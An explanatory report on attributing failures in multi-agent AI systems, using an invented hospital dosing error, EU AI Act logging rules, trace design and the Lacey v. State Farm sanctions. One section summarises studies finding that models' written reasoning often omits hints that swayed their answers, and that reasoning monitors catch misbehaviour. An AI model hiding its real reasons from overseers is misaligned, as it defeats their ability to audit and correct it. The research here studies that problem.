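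Other researchers train models specifically to attribute failures. This requires many labelled failures, which *AgenTracer* (2026) produces by correcting steps in failed runs and planting errors in successful ones. The resulting model is small but did better on Who&When than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a different kind of model, which combines each step with what came before it, what came after it and how the same agent behaved elsewhere. On the failures collected for *AgenTracer*, it found the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time, compared with 75.2% and 52.7% for the next-best method. ASCon had trained on failures from the same collection, so a hospital with different agents shouldn't expect such high scores without labelled failures of its own.

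The table compares several methods on Who&When. The long logs come from Magentic-One and average about 52 steps, while the short ones come from CaptainAgent's teams and average about 9. CHIEF, an earlier method, arranges the log as a causal graph.

| Method | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
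| AgenTracer (trained) | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.5% | 32.8% | 71.4% | 52.4% |

Unlike the other methods, CoLFA had the correct answers to the tasks. Across both halves, it found the right agent in 69.6% of failures and the right step in 46.2%, up from 53.5% and 14.2%. Better models explain only part of this improvement, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in only 2 of the 58 long logs when it simply read each one whole.

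The ranking of the leading methods is less meaningful because their scores are so close. On the long logs, EMFA and CoLFA each found 19 of the 58 steps and BLADE found 18. Published scores are also hard to reproduce. Liao and colleagues list CHIEF's step accuracy as 29.3% on the long logs and 45.6% on the short ones. When Luo and colleagues ran it with two other models, its accuracy was at most 13.8% and 41.3%, even with the right answers supplied. Chen and colleagues left four other methods, including AgenTracer, out of their comparison because they couldn't reproduce the published results.

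### Planted errors and long logs

A dataset can avoid disputed labels by inserting errors deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to a chosen step and then adding a mistake. The location of each mistake is certain, and annotators don't have to imagine what would have happened without it.

Planted errors also seem to be much easier to find. BLADE located 80.9% of those in Magentic-One's runs, compared with 31.0% of the natural errors from the same system. Run length probably explains part of the difference, because runs in *Who&When Pro* average fewer than eight steps. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs that Guo and colleagues used, the orchestrator's stored record differed from the visible log only at the point where the error had been inserted. A method with access to that record might score very well without analysing the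 failure. Guo and colleagues removed the record before testing.

LongRCA Bench, by contrast, contains 1,140 natural failures that average 156 steps. In one of them, a travel-planning team recorded nightly room prices as if they were totals for a two-night stay. A later check corrected a mistake in the budget for food and activities, but the room prices stayed wrong to the end. In half of the benchmark's failures, at least 48 steps followed the root error.

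Zhang and colleagues' own method found the right role in 51.1% of these failures and the right step in 24.1%. CoLFA, using a different model, did about equally well, at 52.3% and 23.6%. Always guessing the role most often responsible on that kind of task would have been right 40.3% of the time, so both methods were only modestly better than that at finding the role.

Pairs of human annotators working independently chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, some because the right label remained unclear. Since two trained people usually chose different steps, a score of 24% partly reflects how hard it is to say which step is right.

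People agree much better on the broader question of whether a failure was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), annotators judged this for failures on a software benchmark, with a kappa of 0.929. A model that could run the code and the tests reached 0.833. Weaker models tended to attribute failures to the task and produced plausible defences of the agent. In a hospital, the equivalent question would be whether the agents made a mistake or the laboratory had put a wrong result in the file, and a model may soon be able to answer that reliably.

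### Rerunning the letter

The hospital could restore the system to its state just before the records agent's step, supply yesterday's result of 28 with its date, and let the other agents finish the letter. This would be better than asking a model to imagine a correction.

Because agents don't behave the same way every time, the hospital would have to run the letter many times with the correction and many times without it, and compare:

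effect of a correction = success rate with it − success rate without it

Suppose the original team gets the dose right in 8 of 20 reruns, and in 19 of 20 after the records agent is corrected. The effect is 95% − 40%, or 55 percentage points. If the correction were instead to have the checking agent ask for the test's date, and the team then got 16 of 20 right, the effect would be 40 points. Who&When's definition treats success as yes or no and gives no threshold for such rates.

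Results like these would still be much better evidence than a model's opinion, and the vendor or the patient's lawyer could repeat the experiment. But the results would show that both omissions contributed. The records agent's omission had the larger effect, but it was the checking agent's job to find errors, and we can't determine which of those facts should count for more by rerunning the experiment.

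### Could a tribunal rely on this?

Civil courts in many countries, and some disciplinary tribunals, decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. On the natural failures in Who&When, even CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the wrong step more often than the right one. On long runs, the best methods name the wrong step about three times in four. Results this inaccurate could not support a finding that a particular step caused the harm.

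Accuracy for agents is higher, at around 65% to 75% on Who&When, but a tribunal couldn't treat that average over many failures as the probability that the verdict in this case is right. It would need to know how the method performs on hospital letters, with this team of agents and this kind of mistake, and nobody has published such a test. Even at 70% accuracy, a health authority that used the method on 100 failures would name the wrong agent in about 30 of them. The scores also measure agreement with annotators who applied a particular definition, which a tribunal need not adopt.

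The choice of definition could decide who pays. In the invented hospital, a vendor wrote the checking agent's instructions. Under TraceElephant's definition, the vendor would have to defend those instructions, while under Who&When's, attention moves to whoever set up the records agent. Each side could hire an expert who used a respectable published method and reached a conclusion that favored its client. The hospital and its vendor could avoid some of this dispute by agreeing in the contract, before the first letter goes out, which definition applies and which agent must check what.

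Automatic attribution is easier to defend as a way to decide what to read first. In a log of 156 steps, a short list of suspects could save an investigator hours, and a wrong suggestion does little harm if a person checks it against the log. But an investigator who reads only the steps near the suggested one could miss the error, since CoLFA's answer on LongRCA Bench was within five steps of the right one in only about 36% of failures.

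The discharge letter doesn't require such help, because anyone could read its three steps in a few minutes. A tribunal would want to know whether the people and organisations behind those steps did what they should have.

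## What a record of an agent team must contain: the EU AI Act's logging rules in practice

A tribunal investigating the discharge letter would need a record of how the agents produced it, but nobody in the invented hospital has decided what to record. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will soon require automatic logs from the AI systems it classes as high-risk and give people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The Act doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain, so hospitals and banks will have to work out which details an investigator would need.

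### What the Act requires

The Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its work. The hypothetical hospital bought its agents, so the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that built its own team of agents would be both provider and deployer.

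Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and major changes to the system, and let both the provider and the deployer monitor how it works in practice.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For a credit or medical system, the article requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A vendor and a patient's lawyer could therefore disagree about whether it is enough to log only each agent's final output.

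The appliedAI Institute's technical guide, *Record-Keeping*, interprets Article 12 as calling for a log entry each time the model produces an output, along with version numbers for the data and a unique number for each run. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging these technical events is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A log could contain every tool call behind the discharge letter and still not show whether the doctor opened the laboratory report before she signed.

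Providers must keep the logs for at least six months under *Article 19*, which activeMind.legal reproduces, and deployers must do the same under *Article 26*. Both articles require longer storage if the system's purpose makes that appropriate, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Logs kept for only six months would still exist if a patient had a bleed after five weeks, but not if the patient sued two years later.

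Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the vendor runs the agents on its own servers and sends the hospital only finished letters, the hospital may have no logs to keep.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

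### Which professional uses count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. Its purpose can be listed in the Act's Annex III, or it can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law. For a hospital, the most important such products are medical devices.

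Applied to the professions in these cases, the rules lead to some surprising results:

| Use of the agents | High-risk? | Logging duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person who applies for a loan | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing a loan to a company | No | – |
| Pricing a person's life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding which emergency patients go first | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
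| Recommending a drug dose | Probably, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Helping a judge or arbitrator apply the law to a case | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Drafting a legal brief for a client | No | – |

Annex III, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the credit rule to "natural persons", meaning human beings, and excludes fraud detection. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that assessing a company's finances doesn't count, even if the owner guarantees the loan. So if a bank's agents misread a manufacturer's revenue as £48 million, the Act would not have required any log of how it happened.

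The discharge letter isn't on the list either. EU medical device rules usually require an outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions, so a team that recommends doses would probably be high-risk as a product. The patient would still have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because that right covers only systems listed in Annex III. She would have to rely on data protection law, medical law or a lawsuit.

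For law firms, whether a system falls under the Act's heading for the administration of justice depends on who will use it. A team of agents that drafts a binding award for arbitrators is covered, but the same kind of team drafting arguments for one of the parties is not, although an invented precedent could do damage in either document.

Under the European Commission's draft, components whose joint output influences a decision count as one system, and the draft explicitly includes agents that work through linked actions. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the rules just by splitting its system into small agents, even if one of them only fetches documents and could qualify for an exemption for preparatory tasks if it stood alone. Adding a human signature doesn't change the classification either. Treating the agents as one system seems sensible, because the mistake in the discharge letter was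 spread over three agents, and a log of only the "important" one could easily have missed it.

### When the duties begin

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product law. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the amendments took AI in machinery out of the high-risk rules but left medical devices in.

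It is less clear when Article 86, the right to an explanation, takes effect. The amendments postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, including the logging duties, but Article 86 is in the ninth chapter. On the text alone, it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

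A system already on the market when the duties start doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. According to the amending regulation, this exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a bank could install an unchanged 2027 credit system in 2029 without having to meet the logging duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Developers of agents often replace the underlying model several times a year, which can change how the agents behave, but the regulation doesn't settle whether a replacement counts as a significant change.

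### A different approach for Canadian banks

Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes a broader approach in its Guideline E-23 on model risk. The final version, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. In July 2026, Friesen wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had under a year to prove how their AI makes decisions.

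E-23 defines a model as something that applies assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, to input data to produce results. The definition covers results about companies as well as people, so agents assessing the loan to the manufacturer would be covered at a Canadian bank. The bank rates each model's risk and applies stricter controls to riskier ones. It keeps a central inventory that records details such as each model's owner, current version, approved uses and limitations. It must also manage each model from design and review through to retirement. These duties still apply when the bank buys a model from a vendor.

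After a bad loan, the inventory would help OSFI find out who approved the system and whether the bank was using it for an approved purpose, which a trace often doesn't show. But E-23 doesn't prescribe a log of each decision, and it gives a rejected borrower no right to an explanation. The bank would also need a record of the run to find the agent that misread £4.8 million as £48 million.

### The discharge letter as a trace

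Many companies use OpenTelemetry, an open standard that lets different monitoring products read the same data, to record what their software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. A span has an identifier, a start and end time, and the identifier of the larger operation it belongs to. The standard's conventions for generative AI set shared names for agents' operations: `invoke_agent` for running an agent, `chat` for a call to its model, and `execute_tool` for using a tool.

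Suppose the patient arrived on 3 March, had her latest kidney test on 16 March, and is going home on 17 March. A shortened trace of the letter might look like this, with the numbering showing which operation contains which:

| No. | Operation | Stored by default | Stored only if someone turns it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole run | 17 March, 10:02:00 to 10:02:41 | – |
| 1.1 | `invoke_agent` records | Agent's name, duration | Task: find the kidney function |
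| 1.1.1 | `chat` | Model's name, number of tokens | Decision to search the file |
| 1.1.2 | `execute_tool` file search | Tool's name, 0.4 seconds, no error | Result: filtration rate 62, **sample taken 3 March** |
| 1.1.3 | `chat` | Model's name, number of tokens | Output: "Kidney function: 62" |
| 1.2 | `invoke_agent` dosing | Agent's name, duration | Input: "Kidney function: 62" |
| 1.2.1 | `execute_tool` dosing table | Tool's name, 0.2 seconds, no error | Result: standard dose |
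| 1.3 | `invoke_agent` checking | Agent's name, duration | Input: draft letter. Output: approved |

An investigator can compare the sample date, in bold, with the date of the run and see that the test result was two weeks old. The next line shows that the records agent received the date and left it out. If the search tool had returned the 62 without a date, the agent would have had no date to pass on, and the hospital would need to fix the tool instead.

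The trace doesn't contain the result of 28 from 16 March, because no agent retrieved it. The investigator would have to find it in the laboratory system and check whether it was already there at 10:02 on the 17th. If the laboratory didn't enter it until that afternoon, the records agent would have copied the latest result available and omitted only the date.

The conventions also leave out the doctor, because they describe what software does. The hospital would have to add its own entries for when she opened the letter, whether she looked at the laboratory report and when she signed. A signature four seconds after she opened the letter would be strong evidence of a poor check, but a signature after ten minutes wouldn't prove that she had read anything.

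### The most useful field is off by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend that software not record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, and recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. With these defaults, the hospital's trace would contain only the third column of the table. It would show that three agents finished in 41 seconds without an error, which would not help anyone find the stale test. In the TraceElephant experiments, missing inputs also made errors much harder to locate.

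Other tools have different defaults, so a hospital can't know without checking whether its records include the contents. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, records traces automatically and includes the inputs and outputs of models and tools unless the developer turns that off.

Storing the contents creates a privacy risk. An agent usually sends its whole history to the model at every step, so a full trace can hold a dozen copies of the same patient's details. Engineers who could never open her medical file may have access to the monitoring system. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives health data special protection and requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. The law doesn't forbid keeping evidence for a legal claim, but the mere possibility of needing it one day is a weak reason to keep everything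 forever.

As a compromise for live systems, the conventions suggest storing the contents separately and putting only a reference in the trace. The hospital can then restrict the contents to investigators and delete them on a different schedule. It could also store a pointer to each laboratory result, with the sample date, instead of a copy. Then anyone monitoring the system could search for letters that used a kidney test more than 48 hours old, without seeing the rest of the patient's file.

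This works only for details somebody thought of beforehand. If the next mistake involves a misread allergy, the date of the kidney test won't help. For high-stakes work, it is probably best to store the full contents under strict access controls for as long as claims are likely, and to keep a few well-chosen fields where engineers can search them daily.

### Linking a result to its sources

A trace shows the order of events, but an investigator usually wants to start from the wrong dose and work backwards to its source. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a format for this in 2013 called PROV. It has three kinds of things: entities, such as a document or a number; activities, such as a search; and agents, which can be people, organisations or software with some responsibility for an activity. Standard links connect them. For the letter, they might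 include:

- the letter *was derived from* the dose
- the dose *was derived from* the number 62
- the number 62 *was derived from* the laboratory report of 3 March
- the dosing agent *acted on behalf of* the hospital

The hospital can also follow the links in the other direction. If the laboratory found that one of its machines had given wrong readings all week, the hospital could list every letter that depended on them and call the patients concerned. This benefit is more immediate than being ready for a lawsuit, and it may be easier to fund.

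But provenance doesn't show omissions. No agent used yesterday's result of 28, so it has no links, and the graph would look complete without it. The hospital could catch known kinds of omission with a rule that compares each linked test with the newest one in the laboratory system.

It is also hard to tell what a model's output was derived from. If the records agent has forty pages of the patient's file in its context, the software can record that it received all forty, but not which of them influenced the answer. A program can search the pages for a number like 62, but the only link between a sentence such as "the patient is stable" and its source may be a citation that the model itself generated.

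### Showing that nobody changed the record

After a serious error, the people who control the log may have a reason to alter it. Article 12 doesn't say how to prevent this. A common technical answer is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. Each entry's fingerprint includes the one before it:

fingerprint(n) = hash(fingerprint(n − 1) + entry n)

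If someone later changes "sample taken 3 March" to "16 March" in the trace, the fingerprint of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate them all. The hospital can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint every day to an outsider, such as an independent timestamping service. The outsider learns nothing about the patients, but anyone can detect a later change to entries from before that day.

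Removing an entry breaks a hash chain, so sensitive contents that the hospital may have a duty to delete are usually stored elsewhere, with only their fingerprint in the chain. The hospital can then delete the contents and leave the chain intact. It should add a long random number to the contents before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number too. Otherwise, somebody could calculate the fingerprints of all plausible kidney results, from 1 to 150, and see which one matched.

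A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software wrote an entry for everything that happened. If the vendor's program never recorded the date of the sample, the chain will protect a log that lacks that date. A hash chain is worth having, but a hospital should first make sure that the log records the right things.

### Why running it again may give a different letter

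Some vendors may offer to reproduce a run instead of storing its contents. Reproducing a letter requires the same model, instructions and tools, and the patient's file as it was at 10:02 that morning. Model companies retire old versions, and hospital files keep changing. A rerun in April would use a file that included the 16 March result and notes about the bleed.

A model can answer the same request differently even when nothing else has changed. Most systems choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Developers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token, but the answers often still vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got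 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. After that, most gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, while eight gave it as New York City.

The cause lies in how computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the results can change which one the model picks, and everything after it can then change too. The answer to one hospital's request can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the server. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the group size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed processing,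 and a hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet can't make it itself.

Replaying a run from its stored contents is more reliable than running the model again. The software feeds each agent the recorded inputs and shows the recorded outputs without calling the model, so the replay reproduces what happened. Fresh runs are better for testing corrections.

### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

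Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they often leave out what influenced them, so this text may not fully explain the answer. An investigator could still learn something important from it, for example if the dosing agent had written "The test is from 3 March, which is recent enough".

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. The researchers first asked each question normally. Then they asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, or the answer hidden in what looked like the file's technical data. If the model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and adjusted for answers that would have changed by chance:

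faithfulness = switches where the reasoning mentions using the hint / all switches caused by the hint

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, and sometimes included an elaborate argument for the suggested answer. Training the model further to get answers right made its reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness soon levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

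But a model could use these hints by copying the suggested answer, so it had no need to write about them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to solve a puzzle to use a hint, its reasoning almost always showed that work. In a later study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught misbehaviour far better than one that saw only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning usually made misbehaviour easier to catch.

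These results are reasonably consistent. Written reasoning is good evidence of a complicated calculation or plan, but poor evidence about a simple influence, such as a number the model copied or an applicant's postcode. The error in the discharge letter was of the simple kind, so even if the dosing agent's reasoning didn't mention the age of the test, the hospital couldn't conclude that the agent had failed to notice it. Model companies also often return only a summary of the reasoning, which can omit even more.

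This matters for the right to an explanation under Article 86. Suppose a bank's agents write that it rejected a loan application because the applicant's debts were too high. If the bank copies that sentence into its reply, it may be giving a reason that is plausible but false. The bank could test the reason by running the same application many times with lower debts to see how often the agents approve it, then doing the same with a different postcode. Article 86 doesn't require an account of what went on inside the model. With good records, the bank could state and check which data the agents used, which rules it had given them, what they recommended and what the loan officer did with the recommendation.

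### When several companies hold the evidence

So far, the hospital has had access to the whole trace, but in practice it often wouldn't. Piernot and Jankov, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), point out that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Companies that connect their systems to an AI service tend to log inputs and outputs, but often don't log the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents or the settings that shaped the result.

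For the discharge letter, the evidence might be divided like this:

| Who | What they hold |
|---|---|
| Hospital | The patient's file, the laboratory results, the doctor's signature |
| Vendor | The agents' instructions, the handoffs between them, the trace |
| Model company | The exact version of the model, its full reasoning, changes to the servers |

The hospital could prove from its own records that the letter was wrong and that the right test result existed, but not that the records agent had received the date and dropped it. The evidence for that is in the vendor's trace, and the vendor would have a reason to emphasise the doctor's signature. A shared run number can connect the three sets of records, and OpenTelemetry has a standard way to pass one between companies, but the number helps only if each company keeps its records and agrees to hand them over.

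This problem has already arisen with a much simpler system. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness too low. The phone company couldn't explain the score because it hadn't done the check itself. In February 2025, after she had been in dispute for years, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone wouldn't be enough. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

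The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components to agree in advance, in writing, on the information and technical access the provider needs. Under the amending regulation, breaches of this duty can now lead to fines. But the agreement serves the provider, which here is the vendor. The hospital, as a deployer, has to negotiate its own access. If the hospital built its own agent team on a commercial model, it would be the provider and could insist on such an agreement.

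The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also give suppliers a reason to keep good records. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. A vendor that can't produce the trace might therefore be worse off than one whose trace reveals a mistake. The rules apply to claims against manufacturers, so they don't directly help a hospital that has to explain itself to an inspectorate or a disciplinary tribunal.

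The hospital's best opportunity is before it signs the contract, when it can require the vendor to store the full contents of every run for a fixed number of years, to record each change of model or instructions, and to hand over the trace of a particular letter within a few days. To check whether the vendor is able to do this, someone at the hospital could pick an old letter at random once a month and ask the vendor where a number in it came from and how old that number was.

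## Lacey v. State Farm: who answered when unchecked AI output passed between two law firms

Even with a full trace of the discharge letter, the hospital wouldn't know who has to answer for it. Courts have begun to decide similar questions about lawyers who file AI-generated text without checking it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, invented citations passed from one law firm to another and then to the court. The citations passed between people, one of whom had used AI tools, rather than between agents. But nobody checked them at any handoff, and the court had to decide who was responsible.

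### From outline to court

Jackie Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm over its handling of a claim, and they disagreed about which internal documents State Farm had to hand over. The court had appointed a retired magistrate judge, Michael Wilner, as special master, an official who handles part of a case on the court's behalf. His order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) comes with sworn statements in which the lawyers recount what happened to the brief almost day by day.

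Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. On 9 April, a partner at Ellis George, who was busy preparing for another trial, emailed K&L Gates an outline of the argument with case citations. He didn't mention that he had used three AI tools (CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI and Google Gemini). An associate at K&L Gates wrote the brief. He verified the cases he had found himself, but not the ones in the outline. A K&L Gates partner read the draft and made general comments. On 13 April, the Ellis George partner approved a revised version, and his firm took over the final preparation and filing.

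Wilner received the brief around noon the next day and started looking up the cases. He couldn't find one of the quotations in the decision it supposedly came from, and he couldn't find another cited decision at all. He emailed the lawyers at about four o'clock. Two hours later they filed a new version that replaced those two citations but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. The covering email said only that the two references had been "inadvertently included".

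Wilner then ordered sworn explanations and a check of every citation. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The lawyers themselves found the second nonexistent case after he ordered the check.

Each lawyer believed that somebody else was checking. The Ellis George partner assumed that the people drafting the brief would do it. The associate thought that the cases in the outline had already been checked. The K&L Gates partner presumed that the final preparation would include a check. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without special training, but that policy couldn't stop a trusted colleague from emailing them AI-generated text.

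Wilner worked all this out from emails, sworn statements and the outline, without any log from the AI tools. The Ellis George partner couldn't say whether a tool had invented the citations or he had copied something wrongly, and Wilner didn't try to establish which tool was at fault. To assign responsibility, Wilner only had to know what each firm had received, what it had passed on and whether it had checked the material. The lawyers helped by admitting what they had done. If the partner had denied using AI, the tools' records would have mattered much more.

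### Who paid

Wilner threw out every version of the brief and refused to order State Farm to produce any of the disputed documents. He also ordered the two law firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 covered his fees for dealing with the problem and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs. The firms were jointly liable, so State Farm could collect the whole sum from either one.

He penalised none of the individual lawyers, because their admissions had been full and sincere, and called the affair a "collective debacle". Lacey didn't have to pay anything either, but through no fault of her own she lost her chance to get the documents. Courts sometimes order clients to pay. The *AI sanction cases archive* (2025) lists a Mississippi case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay $4,000 and his former client $1,000 over filings containing fabrications.

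K&L Gates argued that it deserved no penalty because it hadn't used AI, hadn't signed or filed the brief, and had no reason to doubt its co-counsel. Wilner disagreed because the firm hadn't checked the research it received, and after his warning the lawyers had fixed only the two citations he asked about. He thought refiling the brief without mentioning AI was perhaps the worst part of the episode.

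### A court that judged each lawyer separately

Eleven weeks later, a judge in Alabama took a different approach to a similar chain inside a single firm, Butler Snow. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), two motions contained five false citations from ChatGPT. The judge went through the lawyers one by one:

| Lawyer | Part in the motions | Knew about ChatGPT | Result |
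|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Added the citations while revising the drafts | Yes | Sanctioned |
| Drafter | Checked the revisions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed | No | Sanctioned |
| Head of the practice group | Skimmed one motion and didn't read the other, but let the drafter put his name on both | No | Sanctioned |
| Associate | Received copies of the drafts by email | No | Released |
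| Another lawyer | None; the drafter added her name to one motion by mistake | No | Released |

The judge publicly reprimanded the first three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to show the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their other pending cases, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. That will probably hurt a lawyer more than a share of $31,100 would. But the judge released the firm, which had warned its lawyers since 2023 about invented AI output and had a policy that the partner admitted breaking.

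In Bovens' terms, Wilner held the organisations accountable, while the Alabama judge held each individual accountable for their own actions. The second approach required more evidence, because the judge needed to know who had added the citations, who had opened which draft, and that the head of the practice group had replied to one of the drafts within about fifteen minutes.

Both cases support the rule that whoever signs a document answers for it, whatever produced the text. American lawyers already work under a version of this rule. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules of procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a court certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, as far as a reasonable inquiry can show. Rule 11 doesn't cover disputes over evidence-gathering, so the Alabama judge relied on the court's general power to discipline lawyers. She still quoted the Supreme Court's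 description of the signer's duty as "personal, nondelegable responsibility".

The rule doesn't cover everything that happened, though. K&L Gates paid although it hadn't signed, and the associate in Alabama wasn't sanctioned even though his name was on one of the motions. People can also be held responsible for passing on unchecked material, and a printed name isn't enough to make someone responsible if they took no part.

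In both cases, the lawyers pointed out that real decisions supported the same legal arguments as the invented ones. Neither Wilner nor the Alabama judge, who called this "pure luck", gave them credit for it. Their refusal seems right, for the same reason that a bank should care about a misread revenue figure even when it happens to do no harm.

### A signature without a real check

The rule is weak when a reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority to check properly, because the reviewer can then only absorb the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

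One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that blaming only them hides the part played by the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

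The lawyers weren't in that position, because they could look up the cases in a legal database, as Wilner did within hours of receiving the brief, and refuse to file until somebody had done so. Time was short, but checking 27 citations at five minutes each takes a little over two hours. The drafter in Alabama was the closest to a crumple zone. His bosses had sent him the citations or approved the draft, and his practice group didn't expect him to check a senior lawyer's additions. The judge sanctioned him anyway, but she also sanctioned both people above him.

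The doctor who signed the discharge letter has a better excuse than the lawyers. She could have opened the laboratory report and refused to sign, but she had too many letters to check each one properly. The error was also harder to spot than a nonexistent citation, which a reader can discover by searching, because 62 was a real result and the letter gave no hint that a newer one existed. A tribunal that applied the signing rule strictly would find against her, but a fairer one would also require an answer from whoever decided that one doctor could review so many letters.

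### How often professionals catch AI errors

Even reviewers with enough time miss many errors. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions in four of the drafts. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 didn't deal with the errors adequately, though 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

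This is a small simulation with four errors, and we don't know how many mistakes the same doctors would have made in replies they wrote themselves. But the task closely resembles signing a discharge letter, and it includes errors of omission.

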